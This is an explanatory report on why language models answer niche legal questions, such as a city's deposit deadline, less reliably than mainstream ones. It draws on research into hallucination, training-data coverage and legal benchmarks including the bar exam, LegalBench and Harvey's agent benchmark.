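# How reliable language models are on niche law compared with mainstream legal questions

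## What counts as mainstream and niche law

A large language model, or model for short, is a computer system trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models, and people now ask them all kinds of legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 UNESCO survey in which 40% of the participating judges, lawyers and other court professionals had used ChatGPT or a similar tool at work, most often to look up the law or draft documents.

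Mainstream law is the law that many people write about, such as leading Supreme Court cases, general contract law and the rules in every textbook. Niche law appears little in public text because it is local, rarely cited, specialised, very old or very new. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on rare knowledge of all kinds and describes how a model can do well on bar exam questions but still make false statements about local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts and cases that few later decisions cite.

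### Where law comes from

In law, an authority is a source of law that an answer can rest on. In the United States, federal, state and local governments all make law, and each produces several kinds of authority. Davies, in *An Introduction to the Structure and Sources of American Law*, ranks nine of them. The U.S. Constitution, federal statutes and federal agency rules rank highest, followed by the state's constitution, statutes and agency rules, and then by the city or county's charter (its local constitution), ordinances and agency rules. A lower source generally may not contradict a higher one, although New York State, for example, lets local laws depart from certain state laws.

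Governments publish new acts in order of date, and most of their provisions then go into a code arranged by subject, so the same rule can have two citations. Courts and agencies interpret these texts when they decide cases, and court decisions are also legal authorities. Davies notes that not every decision is published.

The United States has separate federal and state court systems. In the federal system, 94 district courts hold trials, 13 courts of appeals review their decisions, and the Supreme Court sits above them. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports in *Comparing Federal and State Courts* that the states have about 16,000 trial courts, about 46 intermediate appeals courts and 52 courts of last resort. The federal courts of appeals handle more than 50,000 cases a year, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, while the Supreme Court hears argument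 in fewer than 100. Most appeals decisions are therefore final, and they bind only the lower courts in the same circuit, the group of districts whose appeals go to that court.

State courts are the final authority on their own state's statutes and constitution, and the U.S. Supreme Court may review only their decisions on federal law (U.S. Courts, *Comparing Federal & State Courts*). A lawyer therefore first identifies the jurisdiction, meaning the country, state, district or city whose law governs the question.

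### One question, several correct answers

In France, one national statute limits how long a landlord may keep a tenant's deposit after the tenant moves out. According to a government reply to a member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the rule is in article 22 of the law of July 6, 1989. The landlord has at most two months from the return of the keys, or one month if the home's condition at move-out matches the record from move-in.

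In the United States, the rules on returning a security deposit vary by state and sometimes by town. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *765 ILCS 710/1*, which applies statewide, a landlord who wants to keep money for damage must send the tenant an itemised statement within 30 days of the move-out, and a landlord who sends none must return the whole deposit within 45 days. In Evanston, which borders Chicago, the landlord has 21 days, according to the City of Evanston's *RLTO Ordinance* (Residential Landlord and Tenant Ordinance) page. The City of Chicago's *Rate of Interest on Security Deposits* (2025) lists 30 days for the itemised statement under Chicago's own ordinance. Illinois Legal Aid Online's *Getting back a security deposit*, a guide for tenants, puts the deadline at 21 to 45 days, depending on where in the state the home is.

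The answer "45 days" can thus be accurate for Illinois law but wrong for a tenant in Evanston. A tenant there who relied on it would wait 24 days longer than necessary before demanding the money.

A rule from the wrong date does the same damage. Until the end of 2023, the Illinois statute covered only buildings with five or more units. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0224* removed that limit from January 1, 2024. In a town without its own ordinance, a tenant who left a three-unit building in December 2023 had no state deadline for the return of the deposit, while one who left a few weeks later did. Illinois Legal Aid Online's *Getting or returning a security deposit*, an earlier guide last revised in September 2023, was still online in August 2026. It included a note about the coming change to the itemised statement, but its passage on returning the deposit still gave no specific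 rules for buildings with four or fewer units. A person or model relying on that passage would learn a rule that Illinois had dropped more than two years earlier.

### What makes law niche

Law can be obscure in several ways, and a rule that is obscure in one way may be well known in another. The deposit question illustrates most of these ways.

| Dimension | Mainstream end | Niche end |
|---|---|---|
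| Level of court | A Supreme Court decision | A small-claims ruling on one tenant's deposit |
| Citation frequency | A case that judges cite every week | A case that no later judge has cited |
| Place | The tenancy law of a large country or state | Evanston's tenancy ordinance |
| Specialised subject | General contract law | Deposit limits in mobile home parks |
| Age or recency | A rule that has stood unchanged for decades and that people still discuss | The Illinois amendment in the weeks after it took effect |
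| Type of source | A constitution or a major statute | A city ordinance or a local agency's rule |

A Supreme Court decision from last month comes from the most closely watched court in the country, but a model whose training ended earlier has not seen it. Badhe and colleagues call such material the New Tail and distinguish it from the Forgotten Past, old material that people seldom discuss online today. Decisions from higher courts are also not always cited more often. Researchers use the term case prominence for how central a decision is in the network of citations between cases. An appeals decision that judges in every circuit cite can be more prominent than a Supreme Court decision that nobody has cited for a century.

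As for place, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, raise the possibility that a model knows California law better than Wyoming law. They worry that such a model would make American law look more uniform to users than it is.

Local ordinances are the clearest example of law that is poorly represented in the written record. The Census Bureau's *Government Organization Summary Report* (Silva and Wintemute, 2026) counts 38,704 counties, municipalities and townships in the United States in 2025. Their ordinances are public, but they are spread across the websites of competing commercial publishers, which are built for reading in a browser. Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026), in *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, wrote software that gathered the codes of 9,239 cities and counties from these sites, about 7 million pages. They describe this as nearly all the publicly available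 local codes. The 9,239 codes cover about a quarter of the governments in the Census count, which suggests that many local governments, probably mostly small townships, have no full code online. Earlier collections of legal text for AI research left out local law, and none of the 162 tasks in LegalBench, a well-known set of legal tests for models, involves a local ordinance. Law that is missing or scarce in a model's training text, or in the databases it can search, forms a coverage gap.

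Niche law is law with a thin written record, and it includes some of the most common legal problems people have. According to U.S. Courts' *About U.S. District Courts*, people file the vast majority of civil and criminal cases in state courts. Those courts hear most disputes over contracts and personal injuries, along with divorces, adoptions and wills. City and county codes govern zoning, housing, business licences, noise and animals. Far more people will want a deposit back than will ever argue a point of constitutional law before the Supreme Court, and small claims courts exist partly so that people can pursue such claims without a lawyer.

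### What a reliable answer requires

An answer to a legal question is reliable when it states the rule in force in the right place on the relevant date and a real authority supports it. For the Evanston tenant, the correct answer is 21 days, under Title 5, Chapter 3 of the City Code, in the version that took effect on January 1, 2025. A pinpoint citation, which gives the exact subsection, would let the tenant check the rule in a minute or two.

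In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) compare models on law and medicine and argue that good results on medical exams are a poor guide to legal competence. They write that legal work often depends less on inference than on finding out whether an outside authority applies, whether it is still valid and whether another authority contradicts it.

Language models can get the substance of a law right and still fail to identify which version applies. *LexKairos* (2026) tested how models handle changes in the law and found that, on average, 85.20% of failures lay only in the version tag, the label that identifies which amendment or revision applies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mostly erred by leaving the tag out, which accounted for 59.52% of its version-tag errors. When the researchers let it reason at length before answering, that share fell to 30.32%, but the share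 of made-up tags rose from 8.33% to 18.70%.

### Hallucination and the causes of error

In law, a hallucination is a statement by a model that conflicts with the actual law. The model may invent a case or statute, or misdescribe a real one. For example, ChatGPT once invented a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage.

Computer scientists use "hallucination" more broadly, and Dahl and colleagues distinguish three kinds by what the answer conflicts with. An answer can conflict with the user's prompt, as when a model wrongly summarises a judgment the user has pasted in. It can depart from the model's training text, which is sometimes welcome, since a novel legal argument does the same. Or it can conflict with the facts of the world, which here means misstating the law. Dahl and colleagues regard this third kind as the most alarming,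 and one that lawyers cannot tolerate. They also show why no model can avoid every kind at once. If a user's question assumes a rule that does not exist, an answer faithful to the question will misstate the law.

Wrong answers have three main causes, any of which could affect the Evanston tenant. The model may not know the authority, and so miss that Evanston has an ordinance. It may confuse the authority with a similar one and give the tenant Chicago's 30 days. Or the reasoning may be hard, as when the dispute depends on whether a stained carpet counts as damage or normal wear.

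Missing or faulty knowledge seems to cause more errors than poor reasoning, at least where researchers have separated the two. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of Korean-language tests that are not specifically about law, sorted 5,808 wrong answers by cause. It attributed 3,422 to knowledge that the model lacked or recalled incorrectly, and 1,736 to a failure to apply knowledge that it had; the rest were invalid outputs or faulty questions. *BenGER* (2026), a study of German law, found something similar for models that anyone can download. Many of their weak answers followed the proper method of German legal analysis but argued from the wrong legal norms, with no particular mistake in the application.

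Confusion is harder to spot than invention because the authority that the model cites is real. It also appears to be much more common. Manrique and colleagues found that 45.2% of the norms that models cited in answers on Colombian law were real but wrong, while 1.6% did not exist. They used an AI grader whose judgements they had validated against those of human experts. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) reports that when a group of similar statutes was relevant to a case, GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, selected exactly the right ones 58.57% of the time. Worked examples in the prompt made it less likely to leave out the right statute, but more likely to add a similar one that did not apply.

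The usual remedy for missing knowledge is retrieval, which means searching for documents and giving them to the model before it answers. If the search finds the Evanston ordinance and the copy is current, the model can work from the text even if it learned nothing about Evanston in training.

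## Why models know widely discussed law better than obscure law

A language model that answers from memory draws on what its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its predictions, retain from training. During training, a program feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with the word that follows, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. If the passage says that an Evanston landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, "21" becomes a little more likely after similar words. The next passage, on some other subject, shifts the same parameters again.

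### How repetition fixes a fact

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied this process in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, using OLMo, an open model with public training data. They resumed training from partly trained versions and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. The probability of the correct answer jumped after each passage, then fell as the model trained on other text. When they inserted a passage ten times, 100 training steps apart, the small gains accumulated.

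When thousands of pages repeat a rule, training reinforces it again before the effect of the last update fades. A rule that appears on one town's website may produce only one update. Badhe and colleagues add that updates from common material can overwrite what little the model has learned about a rare fact.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect of repetition on models whose training text was public. For a question asking in what city the poet Dante was born, they used software to tag the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of training text, then counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This count is only a rough measure of how often the text gives the answer. In a sample of 300 such documents for different questions, 33% contained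 the answer and another 27% had some relevant information.

The largest model tested, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, answered about 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents linked the question to its answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

The researchers ran two checks to see whether questions about rare facts are just harder. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest linked documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents linked to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many linked documents and barely changed on those with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong anyway. This is good evidence that the model answered correctly because it had trained on those documents.

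They then estimated how large a model would have to be to match people on the rare questions, those with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Extending the trend for BLOOM gave more than a quintillion parameters, millions of times BLOOM's size, though the paper's introduction gives a quadrillion, which is still thousands of times larger. Collecting more web text also looked unpromising, because the large training sets mostly covered the same facts to the same degree.

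### What larger and newer models changed

Today's models are far better than BLOOM, but the gap between common and rare facts remains. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million scholarly works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

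According to the fitted formula, ten times as much literature on a topic helps about as much as doubling the size of the model. A model is estimated to need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic. The formula accounts for only 60% of the variation between results, and references are not legal rules, so these figures are best read as a rough guide.

Newer training methods do not seem to help models of a given size know more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models of many sizes and release dates on 1,400 factual questions, graded into seven levels of obscurity. Among 100 open models, newer ones did not know a significantly larger share of the facts than older ones of the same size. Reasoning skill, by contrast, has been fitting into ever smaller models. Li argues that skills can be compressed, while arbitrary facts have to be stored. A new model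 may therefore analyse a statute much better than an older one of the same size without having memorised any more statutes.

Models can also have more trouble recalling obscure facts than popular ones, even when they have stored both. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and checking whether it could supply the rest. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited. It could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

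Letting the model reason before it answered raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, which is a reason to use a model's reasoning mode for obscure legal questions. It is uncertain how far this result applies to law, because the facts came from Wikipedia, which is covered much better in training text than a municipal code is. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably identify the work of researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

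### Why some invention is to be expected

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model must invent one kind of fact at roughly the rate at which such facts appear only once in its training text. A model is calibrated in this sense if the probability it gives to a kind of statement matches how often such statements occur in real text. This is different from whether the confidence a chatbot expresses can be trusted.

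The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts, such as a stranger's birthday. It runs as follows:

1. Some mentions in the training text are the only mention of their fact. Their share of all mentions is a good estimate of how much fresh text would state facts that the training text never contained. Alan Turing devised this estimate.
2. A calibrated model imitates the statistics of real text, so it produces statements that were not in its training text at about the same rate.
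3. Nothing in the training text separates the true statements of this kind from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. Each person has one birthday and 364 or so wrong dates.
4. Nearly all of those new statements are therefore false.

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 mentions of unrelated local rules, such as fees that towns each set for themselves. Of these, 200 are the only mention of their rule, and the other 800 cover 100 rules, eight times each. The share of single mentions is 200 divided by the 1,000 total mentions, rather than by the 300 distinct rules, so about 20% of what the model states about such rules should be false.

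The 20% is an estimate, and the proven minimum is lower. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to models that answer questions. Its formula subtracts an allowance for chance, which cancels the whole 20% when there are only 1,000 mentions. With 100 million mentions, the same share of single mentions and 90 possible answers to every question, the minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model is about 16%.

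The theorem does not cover rules that follow a pattern, and it does not explain errors on facts that appear more than once. Kalai and Vempala expected academic references to be among those repeated facts, since even an uncited paper is usually listed on several web pages, but models still invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause, which fits what Smith and colleagues later measured. A local rule mentioned five times is also outside the theorem, but a model can still fail to retain it.

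A model can also avoid the bound by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem describes models that have only been trained to imitate text. Developers train them further before release, and could in principle teach them to decline questions they don't know the answer to.

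### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests push developers toward models that guess instead of admitting uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model is 30% sure that a town's deadline is 21 days. It earns 0.3 points on average if it answers and nothing if it abstains. Guessing always scores at least as well on average, so tuning a model for high scores also tunes it to guess.

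They propose stating a confidence target in each question. With a target of 90%, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and "I don't know" earns zero. The model that is 30% sure would now lose six points on average by answering. They want this scoring in the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate test for hallucination would have too little influence.

*The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues, 2024) tested eight small models on 8,920 questions about cases and legislation, such as who wrote a majority opinion. One of them, SaulLM, is a version of Mistral 7B with extra training on legal documents. When the prompt contained worked examples and allowed "I don't know", 81% of SaulLM's answers were right, compared with 63% of Mistral's.

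Most of that advantage came from abstaining. SaulLM declined about 40% of the questions and Mistral about 6%. When the prompt did not offer the option to abstain, the two were almost equally accurate, at 63% and 60%. Across all the questions, SaulLM with the option gave fewer correct answers than Mistral, 49% against 59%. A lawyer may still prefer SaulLM, because a wrong answer usually does more harm than a missing one.

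### What legal training text contains and lacks

American court decisions, statutes and regulations seem like ideal training material because they carry no copyright and much of the text is online. The Pile, one of the public training sets that Kandpal and colleagues searched, draws on 22 sources, including an archive of court opinions from the Free Law Project, a non-profit. Companies that sell models seldom publish what they train on, and Smith and colleagues had no access to the training text of any of the 38 models they studied. The rest of this section therefore describes how easily a developer could obtain each kind of material.

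| Material | Where the text is | What surrounds it in public text |
|---|---|---|
| Published appellate decisions | Free online archives | Later opinions, news and blogs for leading cases, little for the rest |
| State statutes | Legislatures' websites, and a research corpus called StateCodes | Guides and news on common subjects |
| State regulations | A separate administrative code in each state | Little outside regulated trades |
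| Local ordinances | Mostly commercial publishers' sites | A town web page or a tenants' guide, if anything |
| Unpublished orders | Court files, some behind fees | Almost nothing |
| Treatises and annotated codes | Paid services such as Westlaw and Lexis | Short quotations in briefs and opinions |

One copy of an opinion in the training set is not enough for a model to learn the case reliably. An ordinary appellate opinion may be there in full, but if no later court discusses it, its holding appears in only one wording. Extra copies on other websites add little, since developers try to remove duplicates. Thousands of later opinions describe a leading case, each in different words, which helps to explain why models do better on prominent cases.

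The variety of those descriptions seems to matter as well as their number. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, trained models on 36 new documents, including 12 federal appeals court opinions. Some versions trained on the documents themselves, and others on the same amount of text from textbook chapters, blog posts and question-and-answer pages that explained them.

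In the setup closest to ordinary training, the version trained only on the original documents correctly answered 37% of multiple-choice questions about stated facts and 42% of those that required combining facts. The version trained only on the explanations scored 42% and 51%, but it was worse at completing sentences with the documents' exact phrases. A version trained on both rewordings and explanations did best at that task. These figures combine results for law, computer science and medicine.

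The finding suggests that models know less about law when paid commentary is missing from their training data. Treatises and annotated codes explain obscure rules in plain terms, and for many of those rules there is no free equivalent. The raw legal text matters too, because much in law depends on exact wording.

### How a common rule displaces a local one

Suppose a tenant asks a model how long a landlord in Evanston, Illinois, has to return a deposit. Most of the words in the question, such as "landlord", "deposit" and "Illinois", also appear on pages about the state statute and about Chicago, which give 30 or 45 days. Only "Evanston" points to the correct answer, 21 days. If few pages in the training data connect Evanston with 21 days, the other words outweigh "Evanston", and the model is more likely to answer 30 or 45.

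Several findings support this account. *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023), an experiment on how models memorise facts, reports that learning a new fact weakens a model's memory of closely related older ones. Li cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who use the term "knowledge overshadowing" for the way popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge. Badhe and colleagues describe a cause in the training itself, which favours generic answers because predicting a common word is usually safer when a model is unsure which rare word comes next.

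The way a model chooses the words of its answer can make the problem worse. Many systems discard the least probable candidates before picking the next word, so a correct answer about local law may never appear if the model has learned it but gives it a low probability. Another answer taking its place would tend to cite real but wrong law, which is by far the more common error in the study of Colombian law by Manrique and colleagues.

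A model may also give one correct rule and leave out the others. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested obscure facts with several differing accounts on record. The strongest models almost always recalled at least one account. The best open model recalled every account only 52% of the time, and open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 5%. A deposit deadline that varies by town poses a similar difficulty, though the test was not about law.

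The same imbalance affects new law. When Illinois changed its deposit statute in 2024, for example, years of pages already described the old rule.

### When a model can work out a rule it has not memorised

The best reason to expect models to get some obscure rules right is that much law follows patterns. States copy one another's statutes, and all of them have adopted at least part of the Uniform Commercial Code, a standard text on sales and other business dealings. A model that has learned hundreds of tenancy laws can infer that a town it has never encountered probably requires landlords to itemise deductions. Kalai and Vempala's bound does not apply to what a model can infer this way, and a person who wants only the general outline of the law may get a good answer.

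Inference helps much less with details that lawmakers could have set differently. Li gives the example of the year an institution was founded. General knowledge narrows the choice to about 500 years, but the model must still have stored the exact year. A deposit deadline is easier to guess because legislators favour a handful of round figures, but if five figures were equally common, a guess would be right only one time in five.

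Calderon and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning cannot replace a missing fact. With reasoning turned on, models designed for it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored.

The pattern also fails where local law matters most. A city that is content with the state rule doesn't need to write its own, so a local ordinance often exists because the city wanted something different. A model that applies the state deadline everywhere will be wrong in those cities and sound just as confident. Citations are even harder to infer, because a model can't work out from other towns' codes that Evanston put its rule in Title 5, Chapter 3. Even a model that inferred the right number of days could cite an invented section.

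## What exam and benchmark scores do and do not show

The best-known evidence that language models are good at law comes from exams and benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare models. Most exam and benchmark questions concern mainstream law, so a high score is weak evidence that a model knows a niche rule such as Evanston's deposit rule.

### The bar exam

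When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Examination, which many US states use to license lawyers. According to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, GPT-4 scored 297 out of 400, above the 273 required in Arizona, which sets a high pass mark.

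Half of the Uniform Bar Exam score comes from the multistate part, which has 200 multiple-choice questions. The other half comes from six essays and two performance tests, in which examinees write a document using only the materials supplied. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues gave GPT-4 all of these parts in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024).

OpenAI did not explain how it had worked out the percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, found that a figure near the 90th percentile fits a chart for the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than the July group. Martínez estimated GPT-4's rank against three other groups:

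| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who sat in July | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| People sitting for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The abstract ranks the whole-exam score at the 48th percentile, not the 45th, among people who passed. VnExpress reported in *Stellar or so-so?* that the original researchers reject the lower ranking. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part and got the same score, but questioned the grading of the essays.

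The dispute is about GPT-4's rank, and even the lowest overall estimate puts it near the middle of the people who passed. For someone with a question about niche law, the exam's content matters more than the rank. Martínez points out that the exam is very general and does not follow the law of any one US jurisdiction. An examinee could answer every question correctly without knowing any state's deadline for returning a deposit. Martínez also compares the exam to an open-book test for GPT-4, because the model had trained on so much text, while human examinees work from memory.

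### Law school exams

Professors at the University of Maryland gave their spring 2025 final exams to o3, an OpenAI model designed to reason at length before answering. They graded its answers on the same curve as their students' work. According to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025), o3 earned three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4 Turbo's answers would have earned between a B+ and a D.

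The professors could explain two of the weaker results. They had left out a key part of the instructions for the secured transactions exam, and in administrative law o3 did not know that the Supreme Court had overruled a central case. They also planned to make later grading truly blind, which suggests that some graders in 2025 knew which answers came from o3.

A year later, the professors repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, at a higher reasoning setting. Its grades ranged from A+ to B+, no clear improvement on o3, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI’s Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). They suggest a plateau but acknowledge that the small sample could mislead. Letter grades also stop at A+, so the exams might not show further progress by a model that already earns several A+ grades.

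Results in contract law are similar. In a study described by Stanford Report (2026), law professors wrote 40 questions that students might ask after class, answered them, and rated answers without knowing which came from AI. The AI systems did about as well as the best professor. The professors judged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12% of their colleagues' answers harmful to a student's learning.

Models also do very well on the LSAT, the law school entrance test, which measures reasoning and requires no knowledge of law. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* describes the first perfect score by a model. Preventing models from reasoning before they answered lowered the accuracy of the strongest ones by up to 8 percentage points.

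These results are strong evidence that current models can reason through an exam-length legal problem, but the problems test mainstream law. A final exam in contracts, for example, is hard because it requires applying rules from a standard course to complicated facts.

### LegalBench

Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023), in *LegalBench*, assembled 162 tasks with the help of lawyers and legal scholars. In 118 of them, the model interprets a text supplied in the prompt, such as a contract clause or a company's privacy policy. In one task, the model reads a clause and decides whether it allows a party to audit the other side's records. In another, the prompt includes the rule that the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of goods while judge-made common law governs services and real estate, and the model has to identify which applies when Alice sells Bob a bike.

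Only five tasks test whether a model can recall a rule. One includes a question about the four requirements for a class action in federal court, which any law student learns. The closest to niche law is a set of yes-or-no questions about ethics rules for New York judges.

GPT-4 did worst on recall when Guha and colleagues tested it on LegalBench in 2023. It averaged 59.2 on the five recall tasks, compared with 75.2 on interpretation and 89.9 on predicting the outcome under a given rule. Most LegalBench tasks have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50 on them.

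Current models do much better overall. On October 13, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first in Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a public ranking, with a score of 88.56%. The top 50 models scored within five points of one another, and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 80.46%.

If all 162 tasks counted equally, the five recall tasks would make up about 3% of the score, and a model that failed all five could still score 97%. A difference of two or three points between two products is therefore almost no evidence of how they compare on local law.

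Language models also make recall errors on mainstream law. Vals AI gives an example from the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which apply in every federal trial court. The question was where the rules describe notice requirements. The expected answer was Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit, but a version of Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 both chose Rule 5, which covers later filings.

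Guha and colleagues list several limits of their benchmark. All the tasks are in English, most concern American law, and contracts and corporate law dominate. Every question has one clear answer, so the tasks leave out questions on which lawyers could reasonably disagree.

### Test questions in the training text

Researchers often publish their test questions along with the answers. If these end up in a model's training text, the model may reproduce an answer without working it out. This is called contamination, or leakage. Guha and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that some LegalBench tasks might have leaked into the training text of commercial models.

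In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues tested whether SARA, a set of American tax problems that supplies two of the LegalBench tasks, had leaked into models' training data. They first showed models a problem alongside several reworded versions and asked which one came from SARA. After a correction for chance, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90.5%, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o at least 24.5%.

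The researchers then changed the numbers in the problems. In one group, the model reads the tax rules and a person's circumstances and decides whether a statement about that person's tax is true. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 98% of the original problems correctly. Its accuracy fell to 85% when the researchers changed the figures in either the rules or the cases, and to 73% when they changed both. GPT-4o, which had recognised fewer of the original problems, scored about 80% on every version.

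Leakage may not account for the whole drop in accuracy. In the problems with changed cases, the false tax amounts differed from the correct ones by only about 1% to 5%, which may have made them harder to reject. The altered problems were solvable, since accuracy stayed at 95% when GPT-5 only translated the facts into code and a separate program applied the rules.

Amendments to real laws often resemble these altered problems, changing a figure and leaving the rest of the sentence as it was. For example, a city might cut its deposit deadline from 30 days to 21 and change nothing else in the ordinance. GPT-5's results suggest that a model could use the old figure it remembers even when the prompt contains the new text.

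Evidence from more general legal questions is weaker. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) found that the average accuracy of six older models on professional law questions fell by 19.8 points when the questions described key people or things indirectly. That result is based on about 17 questions, and the indirect wording may simply have been harder to follow.

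New questions reduce the risk of leakage. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, o3's training text ended in May 2024, so it could not have included questions first written for Maryland's spring 2025 exams. Leakage is unlikely to explain those A+s unless the professors reused old questions that were available online.

### Long tasks with the documents supplied

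Scores are much lower when models have to produce a complete piece of legal work. In May 2026 the legal AI company Harvey released the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which tests agents, or models that work through many steps with tools such as a file reader. Each agent receives an instruction and a client's files, and has to produce a document that a lawyer could review. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey’s Launch of LAB* (2026) reports that the first version had more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 grading criteria, or about 60 per task.

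Harvey counts a task as passed only if the work meets every criterion. In its own report, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, passing 7.1% of tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 2.1%, although it had just earned grades from A+ to B+ at Maryland and scores 86.52% on LegalBench.

*HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Vals AI's own version of the benchmark, uses 120 tasks that Harvey has kept private, which lowers the risk of leakage. On November 19, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first, passing 27.08% of tasks and meeting 96.30% of the individual criteria.

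The two figures are compatible because each task has many criteria. A model with an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each of 60 criteria would meet all 60 only about 10% of the time (0.963⁶⁰). Gemini 4 Argon did better than that, probably because its errors clustered in certain tasks.

Such strict grading also makes the score sensitive to mistakes in the test. Before Vals AI ran the current version, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no model could have met, each of which would have made every model fail the whole task. Part of the rise in scores since May may therefore come from these corrections.

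Harvey has a commercial interest in these results because low scores for general models help to sell specialised products. Grupen and colleagues also conclude that the best systems will combine several models, which a company like Harvey can do. However, Harvey has published the code and some of the tasks, so outsiders can inspect them. Vals AI uses Harvey's criteria and grading method, so its results are not a fully independent check.

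### Difficulty and obscurity

Gaps in models' knowledge of specialised law are unlikely to be the main cause of poor scores on LAB. The client's files contain most of what the agent needs, and several features of the results suggest that models struggle more with the length and precision of the work.

Grupen and colleagues found that agents that checked and revised their drafts scored 1.5 points higher on average, while agents that skipped review scored 1.2 points lower. These differences are large given that the best model passes 7.1%. Rereading a draft doesn't teach a model any new law. This is only a correlation, though, and stronger models may also be more likely to revise.

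The ranking also suggests that memory is not the main obstacle. Larger models generally store more facts, so the largest should lead if it were. But in the Vals AI table, Inkling 2 Small passed 21.67% of tasks, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 16.25%. Across all models, the pass rate was highest in energy and natural resources, a specialised field, at 30.5%, although the benchmark has only 120 tasks in total, so each field has only a few.

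Scores still depend partly on knowledge of the law. Harvey's criteria can require citations, and Vals AI switches off internet access, so an agent must rely on its training for any authority missing from the files. The pass rates do not separate errors of law from other errors, so they do not show how often agents get the law wrong.

Difficulty and obscurity are separate properties of a legal question, and either can occur without the other:

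| | Mainstream law | Niche law |
|---|---|---|
| Short, simple question | The requirements for a federal class action | How many days an Evanston landlord has to return a deposit |
| Long or hard task | A law school final exam in contracts | Whether a stained carpet lets an Evanston landlord keep part of the deposit |

Exams show that models handle hard mainstream problems well. LegalBench consists mostly of short questions with the text supplied, and LAB consists of long tasks that rely mainly on the client's files. None of these tests measures whether a model can answer the short question about the Evanston ordinance from memory. The question is easy for anyone who has the ordinance, but a model that earns an A+ in contracts may get it wrong without it.

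### What a score implies for a local question

A buyer can learn more about how a model will handle local law from a low score than from a high one. A model that often misreads the contract clauses in LegalBench will probably misread a city ordinance too. A high score is good evidence that the model can interpret a short text in the prompt. The Evanston tenant therefore has reason to paste in the current ordinance, so that the model can read the law instead of recalling it, since LegalBench mostly measures that kind of reading.

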